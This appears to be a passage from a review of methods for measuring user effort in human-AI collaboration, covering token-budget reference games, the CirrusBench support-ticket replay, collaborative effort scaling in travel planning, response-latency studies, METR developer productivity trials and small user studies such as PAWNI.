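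The two-turn game is the non-interactive baseline. Players with more turns should do at least as well, because they can send the same long message in pieces. They should do better when a question would help. Suppose one player has to find out whether her picture contains more beads than her partner's, and only she knows that beads matter. Her partner could easily use 128 tokens describing his picture without mentioning beads, but if she can ask "how many beads?", he can answer "three", and the exchange takes only a few words.

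Eisenstein and colleagues describe this in terms of levels. A game is level 1 if one message within the token limit lets the other player score above a chosen threshold, level 2 if it takes a message and a reply, and so on. The level depends on the players as well as the game, since a player who summarises well needs fewer turns. Nobody can therefore calculate in advance how much a particular model should gain from conversation.

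| Game | Task | Effect of more turns |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Each player sees a position from the same game, and they work out which came first | Gemini models without thinking improve somewhat; GPT-4o and two small open models stay near the 50% expected from guessing |
| COVR | Each sees one image, and they answer a question about both | Mostly flat |
| MD3 | One describes a photograph, and the other looks for it among six | All models get worse |
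| Tangram | The same with four abstract shapes | All models get worse |
| Name-game | Each has a list of people, and they find the one entry on both lists | Models improve, largely by guessing |

The tests covered Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, each with and without thinking (hidden reasoning before a reply), GPT-4o, Qwen-VL8B and Gemma3-12B, with 1,000 examples per game. On COVR, Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking fell from 61.5% with two turns to 58.8% with 16. Without thinking, it rose from 53.2% to 59.3%. The fall is about 1.2 standard errors and could be chance, while the rise is about 2.8 and probably isn't, if the settings are treated as independent samples. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that thinking and dialogue may sometimes serve the same purpose. If so, a provider could spend more on computing to save the user some turns, since the model did at least as well with thinking and two turns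 as it did without thinking and 16 turns.

In the two image-matching games, the players stopped too early. Gemini 2.5 Pro used fewer than four of its 16 turns on average in MD3, or less than 64 of the pair's 256 tokens, even though the prompt encouraged players to ask if they were unsure. In the name game, by contrast, the score can rise without better conversation. Someone who names entries at random from a list of nine will hit the right one 11% of the time with one try and 89% of the time with eight. In the 16-turn games, a program that proposed random entries beat every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with thinking.

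On MD3, people picked the right photograph in 86% to 91% of games with about 60 tokens, a success rate comparable to the models' for less text. Eisenstein and colleagues also found the human dialogues more coherent than those of most models. The comparison isn't exact, because the human games come from an earlier collection of spoken conversations and the players had no token limit. Still, the human games show that shorter conversations can succeed at this task.

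### What a fixed budget isolates

In most evaluations, a longer conversation also contains more text, so a better result might come from the extra information or from the partners responding to each other. Holding the budget constant separates these two effects. It also compares each model with itself, which keeps skill at chess or image recognition from being mistaken for skill at conversation.

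The comparison favors long games. In a two-turn game, the second player's 128 tokens can be used only for the answer, so at most 128 tokens carry information. A 16-turn game has room for 15 messages before the final answer, or 240 tokens. Even so, most models did not benefit from more turns. Eisenstein and colleagues also let the total number of tokens grow with the number of turns, using two versions of Gemini Flash, and still found no consistent improvement on COVR, MD3 or Tangram. Too little text is therefore unlikely to be the main problem. Very short turns may still be awkward, because players can't save tokens from one turn for the next and a polite opening uses up much of an 11-word message.

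A fixed token budget doesn't hold user effort constant, because it doesn't count turns and it treats reading and typing as equal effort. The test also doesn't measure how people cope with a model as a partner, because models play both roles.

In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) show how much this can hide. They adapted Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's matching task to typed chat, using 12 pictures of baskets over four rounds, and tested every combination of people and GPT-5.2 as director and matcher.

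| Director and matcher | Pairs | Accuracy | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and human | 32 | About 80%, rising to over 90% | Low, and falling each round |
| Model and model | 18 | 92%, falling to 77% | About three times as many words as human pairs in round 1, with no decrease |
| Human and model | 22 | Lowest of the four in round 1, with no improvement | Highest of the four in words and turns |
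| Model and human | 17 | About 85%, falling by roughly 15 points a round | About twice as many words as human pairs, with no clear decrease |

A test with only model pairs and a single round would have ranked GPT-5.2 above people on accuracy. In mixed pairs, the conversation took a great deal of work when the person directed, and accuracy fell sharply when the model directed. Some human matchers asked questions at first but stopped, seemingly because they decided their partner couldn't help. People's average ratings of model partners were below 3 out of 5 for qualities such as helpfulness and adaptability, compared with 4.25 to 4.88 for human partners. The model ran with reasoning turned off to keep its replies quick, so a slower setting might do better. In a few model-only runs with reasoning on, accuracy held up better but didn't improve steadily.

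### Replaying a real support case

CirrusBench, released in March 2026, uses real support tickets from a cloud-computing service. Each ticket is a series of steps, each with a customer's message and the human agent's recorded reply. The assistant under test receives the conversation so far and writes its own reply, using diagnostic tools if needed. A judge model then checks whether that reply covers the key content of the human agent's reply.

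If the assistant's reply covers the current step, the judge also checks it against the human agent's next reply, and the one after that. An assistant that gives the customer everything at once can therefore skip steps. Another check is whether the customer's next recorded message would still make sense. The replay ends when it wouldn't, or when the assistant's reply doesn't cover the current step.

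Suppose a recorded case has eight steps. The assistant's first reply covers steps 1 and 2, its second covers step 3, its third covers steps 4 and 5, and its fourth fails. It has covered five steps in three replies, two fewer than it would have needed at one step per reply.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Task progression rate | Steps processed ÷ all steps in the case | 5 ÷ 8 = 0.625 |
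| Logical jump | Number of steps skipped | 2 |
| Normalised efficiency index | Steps skipped ÷ (steps processed − 1) | 2 ÷ (5 − 1) = 0.5 |
| Multi-turn latency | Average output tokens per processed step | 300 or 180 |

The efficiency index subtracts 1 because the assistant has to write at least one reply, so it can skip at most four of five steps. The index is set to 1 if the assistant processes exactly one step and to 0 if it processes none. The definition of latency is unclear about whether the average includes skipped steps. The example assumes replies of 200, 300 and 400 tokens, which average 300 tokens if skipped steps are left out and 180 if they are included.

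### Where correctness and efficiency part

The table gives results for six of the nine models on cases that require tools. A case counts as resolved if the assistant processes every step.

| Model | Cases resolved (%) | Task progression (%) | Steps skipped per case | Efficiency index (%) | Tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 39.8 | 0.261 | 10.7 | 1,583 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.2 | 35.4 | 0.167 | 20.0 | 1,229 |
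| Qwen3-Max | 14.3 | 28.6 | 0.108 | 12.5 | 234 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10.3 | 27.3 | 0.116 | 12.7 | 269 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.9 | 21.1 | 0.082 | 11.1 | 1,474 |
| GPT-4o | 6.8 | 15.0 | 0.042 | 10.9 | 178 |

GPT-5 resolves the most cases and skips the most steps, yet has the lowest efficiency index of all nine models. One reason may be how the index scores cases in which the assistant processes only one step. In a ten-step case, an assistant that handles the first step and then fails gets a perfect index of 1, while one that resolves the whole case in six replies gets 4 ÷ 9, or 0.44. A model that usually gets past the first step therefore gets fewer of these perfect scores. This can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-5 mini also gets far into its cases and has the highest index.

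In one-step cases, the index doesn't measure efficiency because there are no steps to skip. GPT-5's index for those cases is 0.58, nearly the same as its progression rate of 58.5%. This may be why the index agrees much better with correctness in cases without tools, where GPT-5 ranks first on both and GPT-4o last on both. The number of skipped steps is easier to interpret. Even GPT-5 saved the customer only about one step per four cases.

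Ranking the models by tokens gives a different order again. GPT-4o uses the fewest tokens and resolves the fewest cases, while GPT-5 uses the most and resolves the most. But DeepSeek-R1 uses more than seven times as many tokens as DeepSeek-V3.2 and resolves fewer cases (7.9% against 9.6%). Qwen3-Max comes within 2.4 percentage points of GPT-5's resolution rate with about a seventh of the tokens. For a company choosing an assistant, this trade-off between tokens and cases resolved is more useful than the efficiency index.

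### Tokens and waiting

Multi-turn latency is measured in tokens, not seconds. The count evidently includes hidden reasoning, since the thinking version of one Qwen model averages 1,063 tokens per step and the ordinary version averages 190. Including hidden reasoning is appropriate for measuring how long users wait, but not how much they read. The wait in seconds depends on the model's speed. In cases without tools, GPT-5 averages 2,234 tokens per step, which takes 22 seconds at 100 tokens a second and 89 seconds at 25. Running diagnostic tools would add to that time.

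The difference between 22 and 89 seconds could matter a great deal. In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied 324,029 conversations on a French government site where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. Doubling the usual response time lowered the chance of a follow-up question by about 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 23.1%. Nearly all of the drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations. Among the rest, where typical waits were 10 to 40 seconds, the rate hardly differed. In the slowest tenth, where the typical wait was 111 seconds, it was 3.6 percentage points lower than in the fastest tenth. An average token count can hide these long waits, so evaluators would learn more from the share of replies that take over a minute.

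Asking people how good the answer was would not reveal this burden. Chen and colleagues found no clear effect of slower writing on which answer visitors preferred. Very fast answers can even lower people's opinion of a system. A stored answer shown all at once won 29% of its decisive votes on the site, compared with 57% when visitors watched the same text being written. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 240 people that delayed the first word of each reply by 2, 9 or 20 seconds. People rated answers that began after 2 seconds as less thoughtful and less useful than those that began after 9, but the delay didn't change how they used the assistant.

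A similar effect occurs in customer service. Chen and colleagues cite a field experiment in which customers had just dealt with a chatbot that misunderstood them. When a human agent then replied unusually fast, the customers took the speed as a sign that they were still talking to a bot, and their mood worsened. Evaluators therefore need to record time separately from ratings.

### Is the human agent a fair standard?

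Recorded cases have advantages over simulated ones because they contain real customers describing actual problems, sometimes with cluttered screenshots. The simulated users in earlier experiments were more cooperative than people are.

But a recording only shows how many steps one agent and one customer happened to take. If the agent asked for the same account number twice, an assistant can save a step by asking once, but if every step was necessary, an efficiency index of 0 is the best possible result. The same index can therefore mean very different things in two cases of equal length. The length of a dialogue also depends on how well the speakers know each other's way of talking. In the basket experiment, human pairs used about 75 fewer words with each round, so a recording of round 1 would have set a much easier standard than one of round 4.

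The replay can also fail to credit a faster solution. Suppose the human agent asked for a domain name and gave the solution one message later. An assistant that looks up the domain itself and solves the problem immediately saves the customer a reply, but the judge may fail it at the first step because its answer doesn't contain the agent's question. This may partly explain why models do worst on steps where the human agent asked for information. CirrusBench's developers attribute the weakness to models offering solutions before they know enough, which is also plausible. The scores don't show whether a failed answer was premature or a valid shortcut.

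The judge's errors add up over a long case. It agreed with human experts on 129 of 141 replies, but it rejected nine of the 69 that the experts accepted, or 13%. If such errors are independent, a perfect assistant that answers one step at a time would get through a four-step case only 57% of the time (0.87⁴). GPT-5 resolved 9.2% of four-step cases, so most of its failures must have another cause. Still, the absolute success rates are probably too low.

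The replay can't measure the work of correcting an assistant either. The customer's messages are fixed, so after a wrong answer the case ends or moves on without anyone having to explain the mistake. A fairer reference would use several recordings of the same kind of problem, with experts marking which steps the customer needed. The count of skipped steps would then exclude the human agent's unnecessary steps, but measuring correction work would still require a customer who can respond to the assistant's mistakes.

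## Collaborative effort scaling: the task score round by round

A single score for a whole session does not show when the user got something useful. After ten rounds, an assistant that produced a good plan in round two and left it unchanged could get the same score as one that had nothing to show until round nine. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Task Completion Agents are Not Ideal Collaborators*, propose plotting the value reached so far against the effort the user has put in, which they call collaborative effort scaling. They published the work in July 2026 in the proceedings of a computational linguistics conference as *Scaling Collaborative Effort with Agents*.

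A good curve keeps rising as the user does more work. It also has to rise early enough that the user doesn't give up first, so Shen and colleagues treat abandonment as a separate problem.

### A workspace without fixed turns

The experiment runs in the environment from *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024), where a user and an AI agent share a document and a chat window. Either can edit the document, run a search or send a message without waiting for the other, and the software notifies the agent when something changes.

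Shen and colleagues group user and agent actions into rounds, divided where control passes between the two. Counting turns makes little sense in this setting, because an agent may run five searches, edit the plan twice and send two messages before the user does anything. Some rounds contain no user action, so the number of rounds is only a loose measure of user effort.

Collaborative Gym includes 102 travel-planning requests. GPT-4o plays the traveller, using a private list of preferences. It can answer a question, give feedback, work on the plan, do nothing or end the session. A plan's score is the average of two pass rates, one for common-sense checks and one for the traveller's constraints, such as the budget. The score is 0 until a plan exists, and it stays the same after a round that doesn't change the plan.

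### Three measures and a worked session

Shen and colleagues calculate three numbers for each session and average them over all tasks:

overall utility = best score in any round

refinement gain = best score − score of the first draft

usability drop = final score − score at the point where an impatient user would leave.

The impatient user leaves after a set number of rounds without satisfactory progress. This number is the tolerance, τ. The simulated session carries on past that point, which makes it possible to compare what the user would have had on leaving with what they would have had by staying. (Shen and colleagues subtract the other way round, so their drops are negative.)

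Suppose a user asks for a three-day trip to Lisbon.

| Round | What the agent does | Score | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Drafts a plan with a hotel that is too expensive | 0.50 | Yes |
| 2 | Asks for the budget, which was in the request | 0.50 | No |
| 3 | Searches for hotels but changes nothing | 0.50 | No |
| 4 | Replaces the hotel and two restaurants | 0.80 | Yes |
| 5 | Adds a museum that is closed that day | 0.70 | No |

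The overall utility is 0.80 and the refinement gain is 0.30. A user with a tolerance of two rounds leaves after round 3 with a score of 0.50. The full session ends at 0.70, so the usability drop is 0.20, or 29% of the final score. A user with a tolerance of three rounds stays to the end, so the drop is zero.

The result depends on the tolerance, but the 2025 paper does not state which one its results use. In the experiment, a language model rates the agent's progress from 1 to 5 after each round. This rating is separate from the plan's score, so a useful question can count as progress even while the score is 0.

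### Equal scores, unequal losses

Shen and colleagues tested four models in two agent designs. The one-stage agent picks its next action from a single list that includes searching, editing and sending a message. The two-stage agent first decides whether to message the user, work on the task or wait, then chooses the specific action. The same models also planned the trips with no user to consult.

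The last column in the table is the final score minus the usability drop.

| Model | Design | Autonomous | First draft | Best | Final | Usability drop | Score on leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | One-stage | 0.617 | 0.643 | 0.680 | 0.672 | 20.6% | 0.534 |
| | Two-stage | 0.617 | 0.647 | 0.681 | 0.665 | 34.9% | 0.433 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | One-stage | 0.572 | 0.396 | 0.450 | 0.441 | 29.7% | 0.310 |
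| | Two-stage | 0.572 | 0.647 | 0.687 | 0.637 | 33.7% | 0.422 |
| GPT-4o | One-stage | 0.518 | 0.483 | 0.507 | 0.479 | 20.8% | 0.380 |
| | Two-stage | 0.518 | 0.497 | 0.544 | 0.492 | 39.3% | 0.298 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | One-stage | 0.482 | 0.498 | 0.534 | 0.496 | 18.0% | 0.406 |
| | Two-stage | 0.482 | 0.514 | 0.539 | 0.498 | 30.9% | 0.344 |

With Claude Sonnet 4, the two designs have practically the same best score (0.680 and 0.681) and similar final scores, so a patient user would have no reason to prefer either. An impatient user would do better with the one-stage agent, stopping at a score of 0.534 compared with 0.433 for the two-stage agent.

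Most of this loss probably comes from users who leave before they have seen any plan. They lose the whole score, while users who leave after the first draft lose only 0.02 to 0.03 on average compared with the final version. The reported drops would result if users left before the first draft in about 21% of one-stage sessions and 35% of two-stage sessions. This explanation also fits the curves, where the two-stage version of Claude Sonnet 4 starts lower and catches up later. If the experiment used all 102 requests, the gap between 21% and 35% is about 2.3 times its standard error. All four models also have a larger drop with the two-stage design, so the difference is unlikely to be chance.

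In all eight rows, the impatient user ends up with a worse plan than the autonomous agent produces, so whether collaboration improves the average plan depends on how many users are impatient. For Claude Sonnet 4, the one-stage design beats the autonomous run on average if fewer than 40% of users leave early (0.055 ÷ 0.138). For the two-stage design, the limit is 21% (0.048 ÷ 0.232). The autonomous run also needs no input from the user after the first message.

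The percentage drop can mislead when the final scores differ. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a larger drop with the two-stage design, but even an impatient user gets a better score with it, 0.422 compared with 0.310 for the one-stage design. The one-stage agent drops less because its final score is lower. The score when the user leaves is easier to interpret, and anyone can calculate it from the published table.

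### What the extra rounds achieved

Scores rose at first and levelled off after about five rounds for every agent. Refinement gains were small, between 0.024 and 0.054.

Even these gains overstate the improvement, because refinement gain compares the first draft with the best-scoring draft rather than the last. It can therefore never be negative. In five of the eight rows, the final plan scored slightly lower than the first draft. For example, the two-stage version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a refinement gain of 0.040, although its average score fell from 0.647 for the first draft to 0.637 for the final plan. A user normally keeps the latest version and can't know that an earlier one scored higher. Subtracting the first draft's score from the final score would show whether the extra rounds helped.

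Shen and colleagues make two claims about how collaborative runs compare with autonomous ones, and neither quite matches their table. They write that GPT-4o and Llama did no better with a user than without one, but Llama's final scores are slightly higher with a user in both designs. They also write that collaboration consistently beats autonomous work, but this is wrong for GPT-4o's final scores and clearly wrong for the one-stage version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 0.572 alone and 0.441 with a user.

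Collaboration can look good or bad depending on how a study treats missing plans. Shao and colleagues earlier scored only the plans that agents delivered, and one-stage GPT-4o did better with a user (0.641) than alone (0.591). But it delivered a plan in only 74.5% of sessions with a user, compared with 87.3% alone. Multiplying quality by delivery rate gives 0.478 with a user and 0.516 alone, almost exactly the 0.479 and 0.518 in Shen and colleagues' table. The same calculation also matches the table for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama, so Shen and colleagues evidently count a missing plan as zero. Coalson and colleagues instead left out unfinished sessions.

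The two-stage design also helped Claude 3.5 Sonnet mainly by increasing how often it delivered a plan. The share of sessions with a plan rose from 67.7% to 94.1%, while the quality of delivered plans rose only from 0.653 to 0.682. In failed sessions, agents often ignored the user's messages or repeated their own actions.

It is still unclear whether working with a user improves newer models' task scores. *RealCLI* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work through a command line, reports that adding a user raised some scores and lowered others. Qwen3.8 Max gained 15.7% in one software setup, and Kimi K3 gained 11.9% in another. The models whose scores rose asked for clarification and acted on corrections.

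### Who did the writing

Rounds, like turns, vary greatly in length, so Shen and colleagues also counted the tokens that each side generated.

| Model | Design | User tokens | Agent tokens | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | One-stage | 541 | 7,719 | 0.67 |
| | Two-stage | 678 | 10,706 | 0.66 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | One-stage | 4,386 | 4,540 | 0.44 |
| | Two-stage | 1,914 | 11,424 | 0.64 |
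| GPT-4o | One-stage | 5,128 | 4,318 | 0.48 |
| | Two-stage | 4,926 | 10,483 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | One-stage | 2,921 | 6,068 | 0.50 |
| | Two-stage | 3,599 | 7,045 | 0.50 |

The simulated user of one-stage GPT-4o wrote 5,128 tokens, more than nine times the 541 written by the user of one-stage Claude Sonnet 4, and got a worse plan. At 19 words a minute, 541 tokens take about 21 minutes to compose and 5,128 take well over three hours. Few people would spend that long typing instructions for a five-day trip. Some of the tokens may be plan text rather than messages, because the simulated user can edit the plan directly, but a difference this large is more informative than a count of rounds.

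The extra planning stage cut the amount the user wrote by more than half for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but increased it by a quarter for Claude Sonnet 4. With GPT-4o, the agent generated more than twice as much text and the user's share hardly changed. The agent's tokens include searches and planning that the user may never see, so they don't measure how much the user reads.

Shen and colleagues also sorted each model's sessions by the ratio of agent tokens to user tokens. Scores were highest at intermediate ratios, which they call a sweet spot. However, nobody set these ratios in advance. When an agent gets stuck, its score is low and the user has to keep correcting it, which raises the user's share of tokens. An experiment that varied how often the agent consults the user would show whether a particular balance improves the plan.

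### Would people leave at the same point?

The prompts for the simulated user may have influenced where the curves level off. They describe a "lazy user" who gives only one piece of information at a time. If a traveller has four preferences that the agent must ask about, the agent needs at least four answers, however well it asks. A plateau after about five rounds is roughly what this rule would produce.

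Some requests also leave the user with little to contribute. In the example that Shen and colleagues print, the private list contains the number of travellers, the number of cities, the preferred cuisines and a budget of $6,300, all of which are already in the opening request. The simulated user can still point out mistakes, but it has no new information to give.

Sessions could also run longer than many people would tolerate. Shen and colleagues describe a limit of 30 rounds, while Collaborative Gym's limit is 30 agent actions. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) found a median of three user turns in real customer-service chats and six in simulated ones, and nearly a quarter of the real chats had only one. Planning a holiday justifies a longer conversation than most support requests, but the first few rounds of the curve still deserve the most attention because people are most likely to stop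 there.

Shao and colleagues checked their simulated user by showing annotators pairs of sessions, one with a person and one with the simulator. When annotators picked one as simulated, they were right 57% of the time, which is not clearly better than guessing. But a simulator that writes like a person can still fail to give up when a person would. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulated customers with real ones whose purchase decisions were known. The simulator reproduced the eventual buyers almost perfectly, but among people who did not buy, it cut expressions of resistance from 25.1% to 13.5% and raised deliberation from 21.9% to 40.1%.

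The usability drop partly avoids this problem, since a fixed rule decides when the user leaves. But the rule depends on a judgement of progress that also comes from a language model. Zhou and colleagues found that simulated users give uniformly more positive feedback than people do. If the progress ratings are similarly generous, the imagined user stays too long and the reported drop is too small. There may also be an error in the other direction, because real users can rescue a session that a simulated user would let fail. Every session with real people in Collaborative Gym produced a result. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) also found errors in both directions on shopping-support tasks, where simulated users made agents look worse than they were on hard tasks and better than they were on moderately difficult ones.

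A single tolerance also makes all users equally patient. M R and colleagues drew each simulated user's patience at random, from a distribution in which each question is more likely than the one before to be the last the user answers. With their settings, users answer about two thirds of the questions if the assistant asks as many as it can. This method accounts for differences between users but not for the quality of the questions. Evaluators could combine the two approaches by drawing a no-progress tolerance at random for each user and reporting the average score when users leave.

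Evaluators have some reason to report abandonment separately from success, however they model it. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), which also uses simulated users, the share of conversations that users abandoned was almost unrelated to the share that assistants resolved (r = 0.106). Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 37.4% of conversations, a middling share, but had the highest abandonment rate, at 4.7%. The comparison seems to cover only seven assistants, all with abandonment rates below 5%, so the correlation is very imprecise. Abandoned conversations ended with low ratings for progress towards the user's goal, which supports modelling abandonment with a rule based on progress. However, the simulator's stopping policy may have produced that pattern.

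### When effort is worth something

Shen and colleagues argue that some user effort is useful, because people often don't know what they want until they have worked through partial results. In one of their examples, a student gets step-by-step homework answers, finishes quickly and does badly in the next test. In another, a data analyst receives a finished report with hundreds of lines of code and misses the wrong assumptions in it. More effort would have helped both of them. In a third example, however, a mathematician spends so long checking an agent's flawed proofs that working alone would have been faster. The number of rounds doesn't show whether the user's effort was useful or wasted.

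*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) goes further and calls human involvement "intrinsically necessary", though it presents this as an opinion and leaves open whether full autonomy is the end state. Even if human involvement is necessary in general, that doesn't show that any particular question or correction was worth the trouble.

The travel experiment can't test the argument either, because its simulated traveller has fixed preferences and nothing to learn, and the score covers only the plan. A real traveller might realise halfway through that two cities are too many for five days. Dropping one would improve the holiday but could lower the score, because the plan would no longer meet the original constraint.

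Real conversations offer the argument some support. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 249,834 Claude.ai conversations. They found friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, in 49.7% of them. They call friction productive when it leads to clarification, refinement or learning. Repairs, which here include supplying missing material, were productive in 61.8% of cases, and challenges to the model's reasoning were productive in 81.5%. Conversations about high-stakes tasks were also longer than those about trivial ones, at 12.4 turns against 6.5.

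These figures show that user effort is often productive, but not that it was necessary. If an assistant misreads a contract and the user corrects it, the friction counts as productive, even though a careful first answer would have spared the user the work. High-stakes conversations may be longer because the tasks are harder. The labels also come from transcripts, which don't always show whether the user ended up with a correct answer. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) has a category for conversations in which the user doesn't notice that the assistant has failed, and may even thank it.

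To test the argument properly, researchers would need to measure what the user gained from the effort. They could give the student a new problem to solve without the assistant, or ask the traveller to choose between the first and last plans without knowing which came first.

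## Trials that measure people's time and workload

Researchers can directly measure the time and strain that users care about by having people do real work with and without an assistant. Turns and tokens are easy to count, but the counts don't always match these direct measures. In the CollabLLM study, people took slightly longer with a baseline than with CollabLLM, even though the baseline had produced fewer tokens in simulation.

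### Experienced developers with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known trial. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks from their project, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for each task. The developers completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

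Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts had predicted even larger savings, with economists forecasting 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The developers reported the working times themselves, so they had a record of how long each task took. They misjudged how long it would have taken without AI, which nobody could observe. They were fairly good at predicting which tasks would be long, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times in both conditions. It therefore seems safer to ask people how long a task took than how much time an assistant saved them.

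Some developers said the work felt easier with AI, but Becker and colleagues consider the evidence unclear. Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent about 4% of their time waiting for the AI and 9% reviewing and cleaning up its output, and they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Counting the messages they sent would not capture the time they spent waiting and reviewing.

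The slowdown contrasts with earlier experiments on artificial tasks, two of which found speedups of 21% and 56%. In one, programmers built a very basic web server that had to pass tests they could see. The projects in METR's trial averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards for documentation, style and testing. According to Becker and colleagues, autonomous agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution for several of these projects, but typically left out documentation or important tests. A benchmark that checks only whether the code works would count such a solution as a success, although the developer would still have to add the missing parts.

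The result applies to people who know a large project very well. The slowdown was greater on tasks the developers knew more about. Becker and colleagues note that AI could still have saved a lot of time on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

### METR's later data

The 19% slowdown is no longer a good estimate for current tools. In August 2025, METR began another trial with newer tools. Ten developers from the original trial and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the results in February.

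| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so these figures alone don't establish that AI saved time. METR still thinks it probably did, and by more than the estimates suggest, because the trial missed many of the developers and tasks that AI would have helped most. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less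 willing to work without AI.

An outside analysis of the same data supports this explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If most of the missing tasks were of this kind, including them would have raised the average speedup.

Measuring time was also a problem in the later trial. Some developers worked on something else while an agent did a task, so they found it hard to say how long that task had taken. A 20-minute wait is much less of a burden when the user can do other work than when they have to sit and watch.

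People's own estimates of the benefit remain far higher than the measured effects. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. That would mean a two-thirds cut in time, compared with 4% to 18% in the later trial. Newer tools, the missing tasks and the kind of misjudgement seen in 2025 could each explain part of the gap. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 result, reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group.

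An accurate measure of speed can still overstate the benefit. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken much longer by hand but matters little to the project. When survey respondents estimated the value of their work instead of its speed, the median answers were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

### One turn after 36 questions

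*Asking Questions the Right Way* (Sankar, Yadav and colleagues, August 2026), a small study, shows that a turn count can improve without saving any time. It tested PAWNI, an assistant that interviews the user and then writes a detailed prompt for another chatbot. Four people each had a complex task, such as specifying a mobile app or planning a 30-day trip. On the first day, they used a commercial chatbot without PAWNI. On the second, they repeated the task, but first answered PAWNI's questions and then pasted its prompt into the same chatbot.

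| Mean per participant | Without PAWNI | With PAWNI |
|---|---|---|
| User turns with the chatbot | 6.25 | 1 |
| Turns spent on corrections | 2.75 | 0 |
| Words sent to the chatbot | 538 | 2,251 |
| Total minutes | 44.0 | 46.5 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX, 0 to 100) | 39.6 | 21.7 |

The number of turns fell by 84%, but the total time rose slightly. The effort had moved into the interview, where participants answered an average of 36 questions over 3.75 rounds. The turn count leaves out the interview and PAWNI's processing, which together took 37.5 of the 46.5 minutes. If the opening description, each round of answers and the pasted prompt are counted as turns, the average is 5.75, close to the original 6.25. The word count overstates users' effort, because PAWNI wrote the long prompt and users only had to paste it.

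The individual results show an even weaker link between turns and time. The three people who used fewer turns on the second day took 7, 11 and 19 minutes longer. The fourth used one turn on both days but took 27 minutes less on the second. This participant's task had also changed. The first day's trip was for two people with no stated budget. On the second day, PAWNI pointed out that the given budget was too small for two, so the participant planned for one. Without this person, the average time rises from 35 minutes on the first day to 47 on the second.

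All four participants reported a lower workload with PAWNI, including the three who spent longer. Multiple-choice questions may well be less tiring than working out what is wrong with a chatbot's reply, but the largest drop was in physical demand, from 57.5 to 35, which is hard to attribute to a better prompt. Participants wore a cap of electrodes on both days and may have been more used to it on the second. Sankar and colleagues argue that the fixed order worked against PAWNI, but participants had already done the task once, and practice would normally make a second attempt easier.

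Four people are too few to estimate the size of any benefit. Even if PAWNI had no effect, all four would change in the same direction by chance one time in eight, so a unanimous result would not meet the usual standard for statistical significance. The interval for the difference in time runs from 17.5 minutes saved to 16 minutes lost. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge these limits and call the study exploratory. It provides clear examples of people who reached the minimum number of turns but still spent longer on the task.

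### Less mental effort, more editing

Rated effort and a count of actions also led to different conclusions in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, May 2026). The researchers asked 13 people at an industrial research lab to repair faulty plans for a team of AI agents, such as a plan to find the average number of chapters in the Harry Potter books. Each plan appeared as a diagram of connected steps.

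In the basic version of the software, participants could edit individual steps by hand or type feedback and have a language model rewrite the whole plan. The full version also let them merge or split steps, with or without AI help, and give feedback on a selected part of the plan. Each participant did four tasks with each version, and about half started with the full version.

| | Basic version | Full version |
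|---|---|---|
| Mental effort of direct editing (1 to 7) | 4.39 | 3.92 |
| Direct edits matched intention (1 to 7) | 6.39 | 6.23 |
| Correct final answers | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Minutes per task | 8.16 | 8.26 |
| Rounds of editing and running the plan | 3.62 | 3.40 |
| Editing operations | 29.8 | 45.4 |

Participants felt that editing took less mental effort with the full version, although they performed about 50% more operations. The number of rounds fell by 6%, and the time hardly changed. Whether the full version reduced user effort therefore depends on the measure.

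The changes to the plans also matched participants' intentions slightly less well, by a total of two points on the rating scale across all 13 people. The difference in correct answers, 37 against 33 out of 52, could easily be chance. The fall in mental effort is larger, at six scale points in total, but is still weak evidence from so few people.

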